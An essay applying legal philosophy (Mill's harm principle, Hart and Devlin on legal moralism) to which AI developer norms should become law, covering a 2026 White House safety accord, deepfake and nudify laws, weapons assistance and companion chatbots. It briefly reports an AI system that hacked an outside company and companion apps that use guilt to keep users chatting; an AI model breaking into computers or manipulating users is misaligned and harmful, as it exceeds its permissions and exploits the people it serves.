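# Which ethical norms for AI developers should become binding law

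## Ethical norms, law, and the forms between them

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page safety accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls over their models, outside audits of those controls, and a board committee in each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The signatories did say that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

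Whether it does make sense, for these steps and for the many other norms that AI companies profess, is a new case of an old problem in legal philosophy. Nearly everyone accepts that the law should enforce some of morality, as it does by banning murder and burglary. According to Wall (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Enforcing Morality*, the dispute is over which parts the law should enforce, for what reasons and by what means.

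### What changes when a norm becomes law

An ethical norm is a standard of right conduct that people uphold through conscience, criticism or reputation, without state enforcement. Binding law consists of rules that the state enforces. When an ethical norm becomes law, it gains a fixed text and an enforcer, and it applies even to people who reject it.

People in an office can agree that they should not mislead customers without settling when a flattering description becomes misleading. A law has to be more precise, because officials must decide whether someone broke it in a particular case. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced the difference between law and morality to rules about rules. On his account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Law* summarises, a developed legal system has a rule of recognition, which officials use to identify valid law, and rules for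 changing the law and ruling on violations. Morality has no such rules. Repealing a statute against lying, for example, would not make lying morally acceptable.

Lon Fuller, an American contemporary of Hart's, listed eight demands that any system of law must meet at least minimally. Its rules must be general, public, prospective, understandable, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as written. "Develop AI responsibly" is a fine norm, but as a statute it would meet these demands poorly, because no company could work out beforehand what it had to do. The law tolerates some vague standards, such as "reasonable care", but courts then spend years deciding cases to establish what those standards require.

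John Austin, writing in the nineteenth century, defined law as the command of a sovereign who threatens a sanction. Hart objected that this leaves out a good deal of law, such as the rules on making a will or a contract, which threaten nobody and give people a power they would otherwise lack. The objection is a good one, but most of the norms at issue for AI developers would restrict what a company does, and Austin's definition fits those well enough. Trump's AI accord has no legal force, while in the European Union the same companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover for breaking the rules, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reports.

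Breaking a norm can have consequences even when no state enforces it. John Stuart Mill worried about "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as legal penalties in *On Liberty* (1859), the starting point for most of this debate. A company that breaks such a norm may lose customers or staff, or it may lose nothing.

A developer that thinks outside audits are a waste of money can refuse to sign an accord, or sign and later withdraw, but a statute covers it regardless. This is much of why law appeals to careful companies, which no longer have to fear that a careless rival will gain by skipping the same precautions. It is also why turning a norm into law needs justification, because legislatures make mistakes, and even people who foresaw a mistake must obey the law.

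Natural lawyers and legal positivists agree that many sound moral norms are not law, and those are the norms at issue here. They disagree about whether an unjust rule can be law. Natural lawyers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas and William Blackstone held that it cannot, at least in the full sense, while positivists such as Hart replied that a rule can be legally valid and morally bad. The discussion here does not depend on settling that dispute.

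### Soft law

Much of what now guides AI developers falls between conscience and law. Lawyers call it soft law, meaning written standards, pledges or guidelines that carry no legal penalty. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* gives as examples the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. More than 40 governments have endorsed the OECD principles. Soft law also includes voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The 2026 accord had a predecessor of this kind in the pledges that AI companies gave the Biden White House, recorded in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

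Soft law works through reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance. Drafters can revise it quickly, which suits a technology that changes every few months, and governments can use it to test ideas such as algorithmic auditing before they legislate. But a firm under commercial pressure can ignore it.

Pasqua argues that soft law in AI is turning into hard law, and his best example is European. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the EU published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and its demands for transparency and accountability reappear as legal duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024. This shows that ethical norms can become law, but it is weaker evidence that they usually do. Australia adopted eight AI ethics principles in 2019, and they were still entirely voluntary when Pasqua wrote, more than six years later.

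### The morality people hold and the morality they ought to hold

The instruction to "enforce morality" is ambiguous. Wall distinguishes social morality, the demands that a particular group in fact recognises as binding, from critical morality, the standards by which anyone can judge whether those demands are sound. There are many social moralities, and sociologists can study them by survey, but critical morality has to be argued for.

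The difference matters because a society's settled convictions can be appalling. The English judge Patrick Devlin, who debated Hart, thought that a society may use law to protect its shared morality. Wall replies that a society whose shared morality supported slavery would then have a right to uphold it. But lawmakers can only act on their beliefs about critical morality, so Wall concludes that they should want conditions, above all free debate, under which others can correct them.

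So agreement on a norm for AI developers does not by itself show that the norm is right. When six companies endorse outside audits, their endorsement is evidence of the industry's social morality, but the norm could still be mistaken or suspiciously convenient for those companies. Likewise, a poll can show that most voters want AI development to slow down without settling whether it should.

### May the law enforce it, and is it wise to?

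People who argue about AI regulation often conflate two questions about a sound norm: whether the law may enforce it in principle, and whether enforcing it would be wise. The second depends on what enforcement costs and how often officials get things wrong. Wall distinguishes enforcement that is "in-principle permissible" from enforcement that is "in-practice advisable".

His example is a law against cocaine. One critic says the law has no business interfering with adults who harm only themselves. Another accepts that the law may interfere but opposes the ban because its expense, abuses and prison terms would outweigh the good. If the first critic is right, there is no need to weigh the ban's harms against its benefits. Mill drew a similar distinction when he wrote that harm to others is needed to justify interference but does not always justify it.

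Someone could object in principle to a rule that chatbots must not flatter their users, arguing that adults are entitled to enjoy flattery. Someone else could accept the rule's aim but think it unwise, doubting that any inspector could tell flattery from good manners. Unlike the first objection, the second might stop applying, since a reliable test could make the rule enforceable. Wall warns against treating prudent policies as permanent principles for roughly this reason.

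People disagree about what conduct the law may restrict. Some would restrict only conduct that wrongs and injures others, some conduct that offends a community's shared moral judgments, and some conduct that violates a person's rights. Others would let the state act on risk before any injury occurs. The case for leaving most norms to professions, markets and the companies themselves rests largely on doubts about whether legislating would be wise.

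### Six legal forms, from weakest to strongest

"Make it law" can mean very different things. The forms below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Form | What the state demands | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Tell the public or a regulator certain facts | A food maker lists allergens on the packet |
| Liability | Compensate the people you injure | A shopkeeper who left a wet floor unmarked pays for a customer's broken wrist |
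| Conduct rule | Carry on the activity, but in a set way | A motorcyclist wears a helmet |
| Licence | Get permission before you start | A learner passes a test before driving alone |
| Prohibition with civil fines | Do not do it, or pay the state | A telemarketer stays off numbers on a do-not-call register |
| Crime | Do not do it, or face conviction and perhaps prison | A burglar goes to jail |

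The ranking is rough. A ruinous damages award can hurt a company far more than a small fine, and a demanding licence can stop an activity as effectively as a ban. The last two rows differ partly in whether they express condemnation. Wall notes that punishment does, while a penalty may only raise the price of the conduct, which a rich enough company may pay. The state also has milder tools that are not in the table, such as withholding a subsidy or refusing to uphold a grossly unfair contract.

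Rules also differ in when they apply, whatever their place on the scale. A licence or a testing requirement is a prior rule, which applies before any harm occurs. Liability, the duty to pay compensation for harm, applies afterwards, but Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) points out that it also influences behaviour in advance, because the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. The paper adds that the initial burden of a prior rule falls on developers, who usually pass the expense of complying on to customers, while the initial burden of liability falls on victims, who bear the injury and then have to sue.

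Not every duty needs a new statute. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs rely on a general computer-fraud law and argue that OpenAI cannot use the system's autonomous action as a defence.

### What a frontier developer does

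A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. It first trains a model to predict an enormous body of text, code and images, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers called weights. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Staff test the model and commonly start using it to write code and run experiments before anyone outside the company can. The company then releases the model, either by selling access while keeping the weights on its own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. A legal duty could begin at any of these stages, but one that begins only at release would not cover the internal use before it.

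### Twelve norms

The following norms serve as test cases. Developers, legislators or industry critics have advocated each one, and the norms differ considerably in whom they protect.

1. Prevent help with mass-casualty weapons. A model should give no real assistance to someone trying to make, say, a biological or chemical weapon.
2. Test for dangerous capabilities before use or release, where "use" includes use by the developer's own staff.
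3. Publish a safety framework and keep to it. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do on finding them.
4. Report serious incidents, such as a model breaking into outside computers.
5. Protect staff who raise alarms, so that they do not lose their jobs for it.
6. Secure model weights against theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
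7. Do not generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or any of children.
8. Do not manipulate users, above all minors. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely teenager not to log off would be a plain breach.
9. Disclose that an AI is speaking, and label AI-made content.
10. Limit the pace of automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to design and train their successors, so that people can keep checking the results.
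11. Do not treat models cruelly. Whether a model can suffer at all is in dispute.
12. Share the gains of AI widely, beyond the owners and employees of a few companies.

Norms 2 to 6 matter mostly because following them makes worse failures less likely. A company's failure to publish a document, for example, does not by itself injure anyone. Violating Norm 7, by contrast, wrongs an identifiable person.

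Several of the twelve norms are already law somewhere, at least in part. Legislators in the American states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count that Curl and Rozenshtein cite. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent once someone notifies them. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to make watermarking possible, and the state's SB 243 addresses psychological harm from chatbots. Two frontier safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover parts of norms 3 and 4, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Far fewer laws cover the norms at the end of the list. Most states have only set up advisory groups on the economic effects of AI, and cruelty to models fits none of the six kinds of harm that Curl and Rozenshtein use to classify the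 field.

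## The harm test: forbid what wrongs and injures others

Mill gave the best-known answer to the question of which parts of morality the law may enforce. He held that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is not reason enough, and neither is the fact that others find the conduct wrong or disgusting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the state may stop a man from beating someone up, but not from smashing his own property just because a bystander hates watching it.

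### What counts as harm

Mill never defined harm. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who defended a version of Mill's principle in four volumes on the criminal law, defined it as a setback to someone's interest that results from another person's wrongful act or omission. An interest is anything in which a person has a stake, such as health, savings or a good name. A tennis player who loses a final suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged her, so she has not suffered a harm in Feinberg's sense. Someone who breaks a promise that nobody was relying on may do wrong, but he sets back no interest, so he does no harm.

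A real harm is a reason for a ban but does not justify one by itself. Feinberg also required that the ban would probably work and that no equally effective measure would do less damage to other values.

Much dangerous conduct might not hurt anyone, so in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of the four volumes, Feinberg added rules for judging risk. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the law may intervene, and vice versa. Legislators then weigh the harm's combined gravity and probability against the value of the conduct to the person who engages in it and to others. Driving kills people every day but remains legal because so much depends on it. Legislators would ban juggling knives in crowds if it killed as many people, because much less depends on it.

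To apply this test to a proposed rule, one has to say which interest suffers, whose interest it is, whether anyone acted wrongly, who caused the setback, and whether the victim consented. The answers are obvious for burglary. A boxer has an interest in keeping his nose unbroken, but an opponent who breaks it does not wrong him, because he consented to the fight. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill’s Harm Principle*, gives consent an even larger role. He argues that the law may prevent non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it, and that Mill's line between conduct that affects oneself and conduct that affects others is not fundamental.

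Joseph Raz, an Oxford legal philosopher, based the harm principle on personal autonomy. An autonomous person has the mental capacity to choose, an adequate range of valuable options, and enough independence from other people's control. On this view, harming someone means diminishing their prospects. Raz thought governments could promote any sound moral goal by gentler means, such as subsidies, but could use coercion only to prevent harm. Unlike Feinberg, he accepted that the law may sometimes protect people from themselves.

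Raz's definition handles some cases badly. A slap hurts without removing any of the victim's options, and an animal can suffer although it is not autonomous on any standard account. Norm 11, against cruelty to AI models, raises the same problem. A model that could suffer would have an interest in not suffering, which is enough for Feinberg's definition, but it might not be autonomous, as Raz's definition requires.

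### Sexual images of real people

Norm 7 is the easiest of the twelve to defend by this test, at least where the fake sexual image shows a real person. She is identifiable, and her privacy and reputation are at stake. Anyone who makes and circulates such an image without asking her wrongs her. If she asked for the image herself, she has not been wronged.

The criminal part of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) follows these steps closely. It covers authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from the real thing. Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime if she did not consent, she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially, it is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher either intended or caused harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm. Consent to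 the making of an image does not count as consent to its publication. The maximum prison term is two years. For images of minors, prosecutors need not prove harm or lack of consent, only an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to gratify someone's sexual desire, and the maximum is three years.

The first person convicted under the Act, an Ohio man named James Strahler, was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). His sentence is a poor measure of the Act's force because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. The Act criminalizes publication, so it applied to Strahler but not to any of the companies whose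 tools he used.

Platforms have a separate duty to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. Its early action against the makers of "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, consisted of warning letters to 12 companies. FTC officials reminded the companies of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints about platforms that had ignored requests. The duty may also not cover some AI developers. It applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, as the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains, and a company that only generates images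 may not run one.

Minnesota has gone further and regulated the tool. Its 2026 law bars any site or app from letting users generate realistic fake nudes of an identifiable person, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps*. Only one legislator voted against it. xAI, whose chatbot Grok had reportedly produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, sued to block the law, arguing that it was an overbroad ban on speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, citing "the undisputed harm stemming from AI-nudification technology", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in the state before that ruling.

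The ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Masnick (2026) points out on the technology blog Techdirt that the law also covers consensual images. Mill's principle does not support banning those, because they wrong nobody.

Critics of the federal Act object to its side effects. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls such images "a serious and gendered harm" but the Act a weapon of mass censorship. The Act's incentives give her some support. A platform is safe from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith but risks a large fine if it leaves up an unlawful one, so a cautious platform will remove nearly anything on request. Her objection is to how the law is designed, and it doesn't weaken the case for having some law on the subject.

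The rest of Norm 7, which forbids sexual images of children who do not exist, is harder to justify under the harm test, because the images show no real child whose interests could be set back. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing such images at home, though the defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing them. Supporters of a ban can argue that the images encourage the abuse of real children or make real victims harder for the police to find, but these claims of indirect harm need evidence. Or they can argue that the images should be banned simply because they are vile, which is the kind of reason that Devlin accepted and Mill ruled out.

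### Help with weapons

A model's instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen lead to deaths only if a user uses them to commit a crime, so supporters of Norm 1 have to show why the developer should answer for what the user did.

Ferzan's *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013) sets out the position that Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch take in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). They hold that a law may target conduct that merely leads to harm, even through someone else's choice, but only within two limits. First, the eventual harm must be something the law could forbid people from causing directly. They therefore reject the argument that the state may ban drugs because drugs make people lazy, since laziness is not a crime. Second, the harm must be fairly attributable to the person whose conduct the law restricts, which depends on how far we can reasonably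 expect her to guard against what other people do.

Mass murder easily satisfies the first limit. Attribution is harder, as the far milder case of begging shows. Some police theorists hold that beggars attract worse crime because their presence signals to criminals that nobody is watching the street. *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms* objects that arresting beggars for this reason punishes them for consequences they never intended. It argues that a person should answer for another's crime only when she is "normatively involved" in it, and that there must be reasons for saying so in advance.

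A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar is not involved in a later burglary unless he knew of the plan and helped the customer choose the tool. AI developers fall between these two cases. No employee hears the individual request, but the company knows that a few of its many users will ask for help with crimes, and it decides how its model responds to them. Feinberg would probably have thought this enough to justify legal intervention. He held that the law could prohibit violent fiction that leads to imitation if its makers contributed to the violence recklessly or negligently, and a developer that ignores a known danger is at least negligent.

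How much the developer contributes also matters. A model that repeats a textbook's account of how viruses spread adds almost nothing to a killer's chances of success, while one that corrects the mistakes in his laboratory method may add a great deal. Feinberg's weighing rules support this. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten million answers on microbiology helps someone kill a thousand people. That is one expected death for every ten thousand answers, which is far too many. But students, doctors and researchers get nearly all the value of such answers, and nearly all the danger comes from a small number of detailed instructions. A law can forbid those instructions with little loss to anyone else.

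Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty*, the sale of poisons. He accepted warning labels and a register where sellers would record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would burden everyone who wanted the substance for a good reason. A fair modern equivalent would be to require developers to verify the identity of users who want advanced laboratory help, and to keep records.

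Another argument for Norm 1 avoids the question of who answers for the crime. Duff and Marshall (2014), in *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles*, point out that lawyers use the term "harm principle" for two ideas. One allows the law to forbid conduct that wrongfully causes or risks harm. The other allows a prohibition whenever it would efficiently prevent harm, even if the forbidden conduct is not itself harmful. Mill's words permit both readings, as *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* explains.

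The choice matters for AI because failing to publish a safety framework (Norm 3) injures nobody and is hard to call a risky act, yet a law requiring publication might prevent injuries. The preventive reading would support such a law, but without limits it would also support arresting the beggars if that reduced crime. This danger seems smaller when the duty falls on a company that chose its line of business and faces a fine for neglecting it. Banks must already check their customers for money laundering, and few people think this is unjust to banks.

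### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant and remembers earlier conversations. An adult who uses one too much chose to use it, and the sleep, money and friendships at stake are his own. Feinberg rejected "hard" paternalism, in which the state overrides a person's will for his own good, so he would not have allowed a ban. But he accepted "soft" paternalism, which interferes only to give effect to what the person really wants. This leaves room for rules against deception, because someone who believes he is writing to a human has not agreed to confide in a machine.

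Someone who consents to a conversation also does not necessarily consent to every technique for prolonging it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells by users of popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is good evidence that the tactics work, though staying for a few more messages is a small setback. The case against them is stronger on Raz's account, because they attack the user's independence directly.

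Evidence of lasting damage is weaker. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 adults and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

Mill applied his principle only to adults, and a 13-year-old's agreement to a chatbot's terms of service is weak evidence of consent. For children, then, the harm test should set consent aside and ask only whether the chatbot set back the child's interests and wronged the child. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. The gravest evidence comes from individual deaths, such as that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months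 of talking to a character on the Character.AI app. Single cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, and with so many young users, some would have died anyway.

Legislators in California and New York have regulated companion chatbots without waiting for better data. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human. An earlier draft of the California bill would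 also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users hooked, but legislators dropped that provision.

The dropped part looks easy to defend under Feinberg's rules, at least for minors. The possible harm is grave, no one knows how likely it is, and the conduct has almost no value, because no child benefits from a chatbot that pleads with her to stay. A ban on all companion chatbots for minors would need more evidence, since some lonely teenagers may benefit from them.

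### Losing a job to a better product

An illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator may lose her income and the work she trained for. This is a worse setback than many crimes cause, but if the clients switched because the generator was cheaper or better, usually nobody has wronged her. *On Liberty* argues that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the loss of others, and that society should step in only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force. This is partly because the losers had no right to the customers, and partly because people in general are better off with competition.

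She does have a complaint if the company copied her work unlawfully to train the generator, or lied to her clients about it. The copying or the lie would wrong her even if she had kept every client.

Mill's argument assumes that people who lose in one contest can enter others, and that competition leaves people in general better off. Those assumptions might fail if AI took most jobs within a few years. Even then, selling a useful product would not in itself be a wrong. The job losses would be a reason to help the people who lost out, which is closer to Norm 12, on sharing the gains. Raz's version of the harm principle has more room for this than Feinberg's. Raz thought the state could justify coercive taxation by protecting everyone's autonomy, and people with no decent options left have lost much of theirs.

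### Whether the test still limits anything

Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argued that the harm principle had become so widely accepted that it could no longer settle disputes. Campaigners who had once called prostitution, pornography and drug use immoral had begun to call them harmful instead. Both sides of nearly every dispute could then point to harms, and the principle contains no method for comparing one harm with another.

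AI policy has many new examples of the problem Harcourt described. A critic of unlabelled AI poetry can say it erodes trust in human writing. People who want to ban the release of model weights cite bioterrorism, and their opponents cite the harm of leaving a powerful technology to a few companies. Ferzan thinks the problem has grown since Harcourt wrote, because so many laws now forbid conduct only to prevent a later crime.

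The best reply is that Harcourt attacks a loose version of the principle. Edwards notes in *Harm Principles* that there are many harm principles and that many objections apply only to some of them. If any bad effect counts as harm, the principle excludes almost nothing. Feinberg's version is narrower, as the poetry complaint shows. A reader who paid for a book because the cover said a human wrote it has lost money to a deception, and a rule against false labels would protect him. But "trust in human writing" belongs to nobody in particular, and a poet who uses AI without hiding it wrongs no one by weakening that trust. So the test supports a rule against deceiving buyers, but not one requiring a label on every poem.

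The drawback of this reply is that most of the filtering comes from asking whether someone acted wrongly, which depends on what people owe each other. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, describes Raz as holding that judgments about harm rest on prior judgments about rights and duties. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, concludes that neither a plain conception of harm nor the moralised ones he considers make the principle plausible. That seems too harsh, since the principle still rules out bans on conduct that sets back nobody's interests, and some proposed AI rules are such bans. But Harcourt is right about ranking harms. When two real harms conflict, as they do over open weights, Feinberg's rules identify the factors to consider but leave the legislator to decide how much each one counts.

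### Whether companies can claim its protection

Mill wanted to protect individuals from the majority, and a corporation is not an individual. Mill himself wrote in *On Liberty* that "trade is a social act", so selling to the public falls within society's jurisdiction. He favoured free trade because it worked better, and he treated controls on adulterated food or dangerous workplaces as questions of good policy, not of individual liberty. On this view, a frontier developer cannot cite Mill against a testing requirement, though it can still argue that the requirement is useless or too expensive.

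Other arguments for the harm test also weaken when applied to companies. Simester and von Hirsch insist on wrongdoing because people have a moral right not to be "falsely censured as criminals", and Raz feared criminal penalties because prison restricts nearly all of a person's choices. A civil fine on a large company does neither. The arguments become strong again if a law threatens an engineer with prison or penalizes a hobbyist who publishes a small model.

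The harm principle also applies to rules on companies when those rules limit what customers may do. Mill objected to bans on selling certain goods, such as opium, because they infringe the buyer's liberty, whatever their effect on the seller. A law that forbids companies to offer romantic chatbots to adults formally binds only the companies, but it also restricts adults who want to use them. Milder rules can limit customers' choices too. Simester and von Hirsch noted that compulsory airbags make cars more expensive, so drivers with little money lose the option of a cheap, less safe one. Ferzan thinks they were too relaxed about such laws, since limiting what shops may sell also limits what people may drink.

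Mill thought alcohol dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A company whose companion app earns more the longer users stay online has a similar interest in overuse, so by Mill's reasoning the state could restrict how the company keeps people talking while leaving adults free to talk to the app.

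## Legal moralism: the law may enforce shared moral judgments

Legal moralists hold that an act's immorality can itself be a reason to forbid it, even if it injures nobody. Many people who generally like Mill's harm principle would still ban sex with corpses because they find it immoral. AI keeps creating new cases of this sort, because image generators, robots and companion chatbots let people do things that others find depraved but that have no obvious victim.

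### Devlin's argument

In 1954 the British government appointed a committee under Sir John Wolfenden to review the laws on homosexuality and prostitution. Sex between men was then a crime, even in private. The committee's 1957 report recommended legalising it for consenting adults. Robert George, an American legal philosopher, quotes its reasoning in *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* (1990). The committee wrote that the law has no duty "to concern itself with immorality as such" and that part of private morality is "not the law's business".

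Patrick Devlin, then a High Court judge, attacked this reasoning in a 1959 lecture. *Legislating Morality* (Bassham, 2012) reconstructs his argument. Devlin argued that no society can exist without shared moral principles, which he called "the invisible bonds of common thought". A society may protect whatever it needs in order to exist, so it may use the law to protect its shared morality. Devlin compared immorality to treason. A particular act of treason might do the state no damage, but the state may still punish it because treason can bring a state down. He thought breaches of the moral code were dangerous in the same way, so no category of them could be permanently exempt from the law.

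Devlin described how private vice might hurt a society in several ways. A habitual drunkard becomes less useful to other people. One drunkard matters little, but a country where half the population got drunk every night would be in trouble. He also thought that most people take their morality as a whole, usually from religion, so losing one part of it weakens their commitment to the rest.

He thought the law should enforce only a minimum standard, not punish every vice. Legislators, in his view, should allow as much freedom as society can safely bear, respect privacy, and remember that tolerance changes between generations. His test was whether an ordinary reasonable person, or a jury of twelve after discussion, would find the conduct intolerable, not merely disapprove of it. By 1964 he publicly supported the reform that the Wolfenden committee had proposed, but he still rejected the committee's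 reasoning.

### Hart's replies

H. L. A. Hart's main reply to Devlin was *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). If Devlin was predicting that a society would collapse unless it enforced its morality, he needed evidence, and there was little. Several European countries had already decriminalised homosexual acts, despite strong public disapproval, without collapsing. If Devlin meant that a society consists of its shared morality, any change in that morality replaces one society with another. This makes his claim true by definition, but it gives no reason to prevent the change.

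Devlin replied that he had only claimed that breaches of morality are *capable* of threatening society. Bassham thinks Hart was unfair to this reply, since Devlin required much more than that to justify imprisonment. But a legislator eventually needs evidence that the conduct is a threat, and Devlin never supplied it. Since then, much of Europe has lost its religion and repealed many of its morals laws without moral anarchy following, which weakens his case.

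A different defence is that a majority may preserve its moral environment because it values that environment, whether or not society would otherwise collapse. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* (Cuypers, 2024) describes Hart's response that moralities have always changed, and that he saw no reason why the morality of 1950s England deserved to be the last. Conformity out of fear, with no victim to protect, seemed to him closer to taboo than to morality. He also distinguished democracy from "moral populism", the belief that a large enough majority settles what is right and may not be challenged.

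Devlin made a stronger argument when he listed the crimes that Mill's principle would abolish, including bigamy, incest and cruelty to animals. Hart had to amend the principle to keep some of them. He counted the suffering of animals as harm, and he accepted that the law may protect people from themselves, which explains why a victim's consent is no defence to murder. He justified the law against bigamy as protection against offence, arguing that the bigamist's public ceremony outrages religious feelings and that the law treats him as a nuisance without judging his private morals. Devlin objected that offence and paternalism could bring back most of the morals laws Hart wanted to remove. Bassham thinks Devlin has a slight edge on this point but Hart wins the debate overall.

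Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, notes that when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, well over half of the contributors preferred Devlin. Legal scholars had once thought that Hart had won outright.

Hart's replies suggest a way to sort modern bans by whether their supporters rely on moral judgment or on harm or offence. Supporters are relying on moral judgment if they would keep the ban even if the conduct never led to anyone's injury and nobody who would be upset by it ever found out.

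### Prejudice and the later defenders

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, accepted that a community's morality counts in lawmaking but thought Devlin had misidentified it. *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals* (1966) argues that even a strongly held belief is not a moral position if it rests on prejudice against a kind of person, on a personal aversion ("they make me sick"), on a plainly false factual claim, or on repeating what the neighbours think. The believer must also be willing to apply the same reason to other cases. On this view, a legislator must examine why voters loathe something as well as how many do.

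This excludes a lot of bad law, but Bassham points out that it leaves in place any morals law that rests on sincere and consistent conviction. Defenders of such laws have mostly given up Devlin's prediction of collapse. George argued in *Making Men Moral* (1993) that people grow up in a moral environment as well as a physical one, and that government may protect the moral one from pollution. Michael Moore argued in *Placing Blame* (1997) that the criminal law exists to give wrongdoers what they deserve, so any moral wrong provides some reason to criminalise it. But he meant acts that are actually wrong, whatever the public believes, and he thought the value of liberty often outweighs this reason. Wall's *The Hart/Devlin Debate* (2023) likewise defends a moralism based on critical morality instead of a society's accepted views.

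Antony Duff's version of legal moralism is the most useful for AI. In *The Realm of Criminal Law* (2018) and earlier work, he argued that the criminal law should concern itself with public wrongs, those that are properly the business of the whole political community. A man who cheats on his wife does wrong but answers for it to her, whereas a man who beats his wife also answers to his fellow citizens, even if he does it at home. People disagree about what is the community's business, and Duff's test doesn't resolve that, but it requires moralists to explain why strangers are entitled to intervene.

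### Sexual images of children who do not exist

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a minor. In 1982, the Court had let states ban real child pornography because producing it requires the abuse of a child. It reasoned that virtual images record no crime and that producing them creates no victims. The government argued that the images arouse paedophiles and help them groom children, but the Court held that a mere tendency to encourage crime was not enough to justify a ban.

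Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which banned computer images that a viewer could not distinguish from a real child. It also banned obscene depictions of minors in any form, including cartoons, whether or not the child exists. American juries judge obscenity partly by their community's standards, a test similar to Devlin's twelve people. But a 1969 precedent protects the possession of obscene material at home, and the August 2026 appeals ruling on AI-generated images is consistent with that precedent. In England and Wales, a 2009 statute goes further by criminalising possession of pornographic images of children, even drawings, if they are grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.

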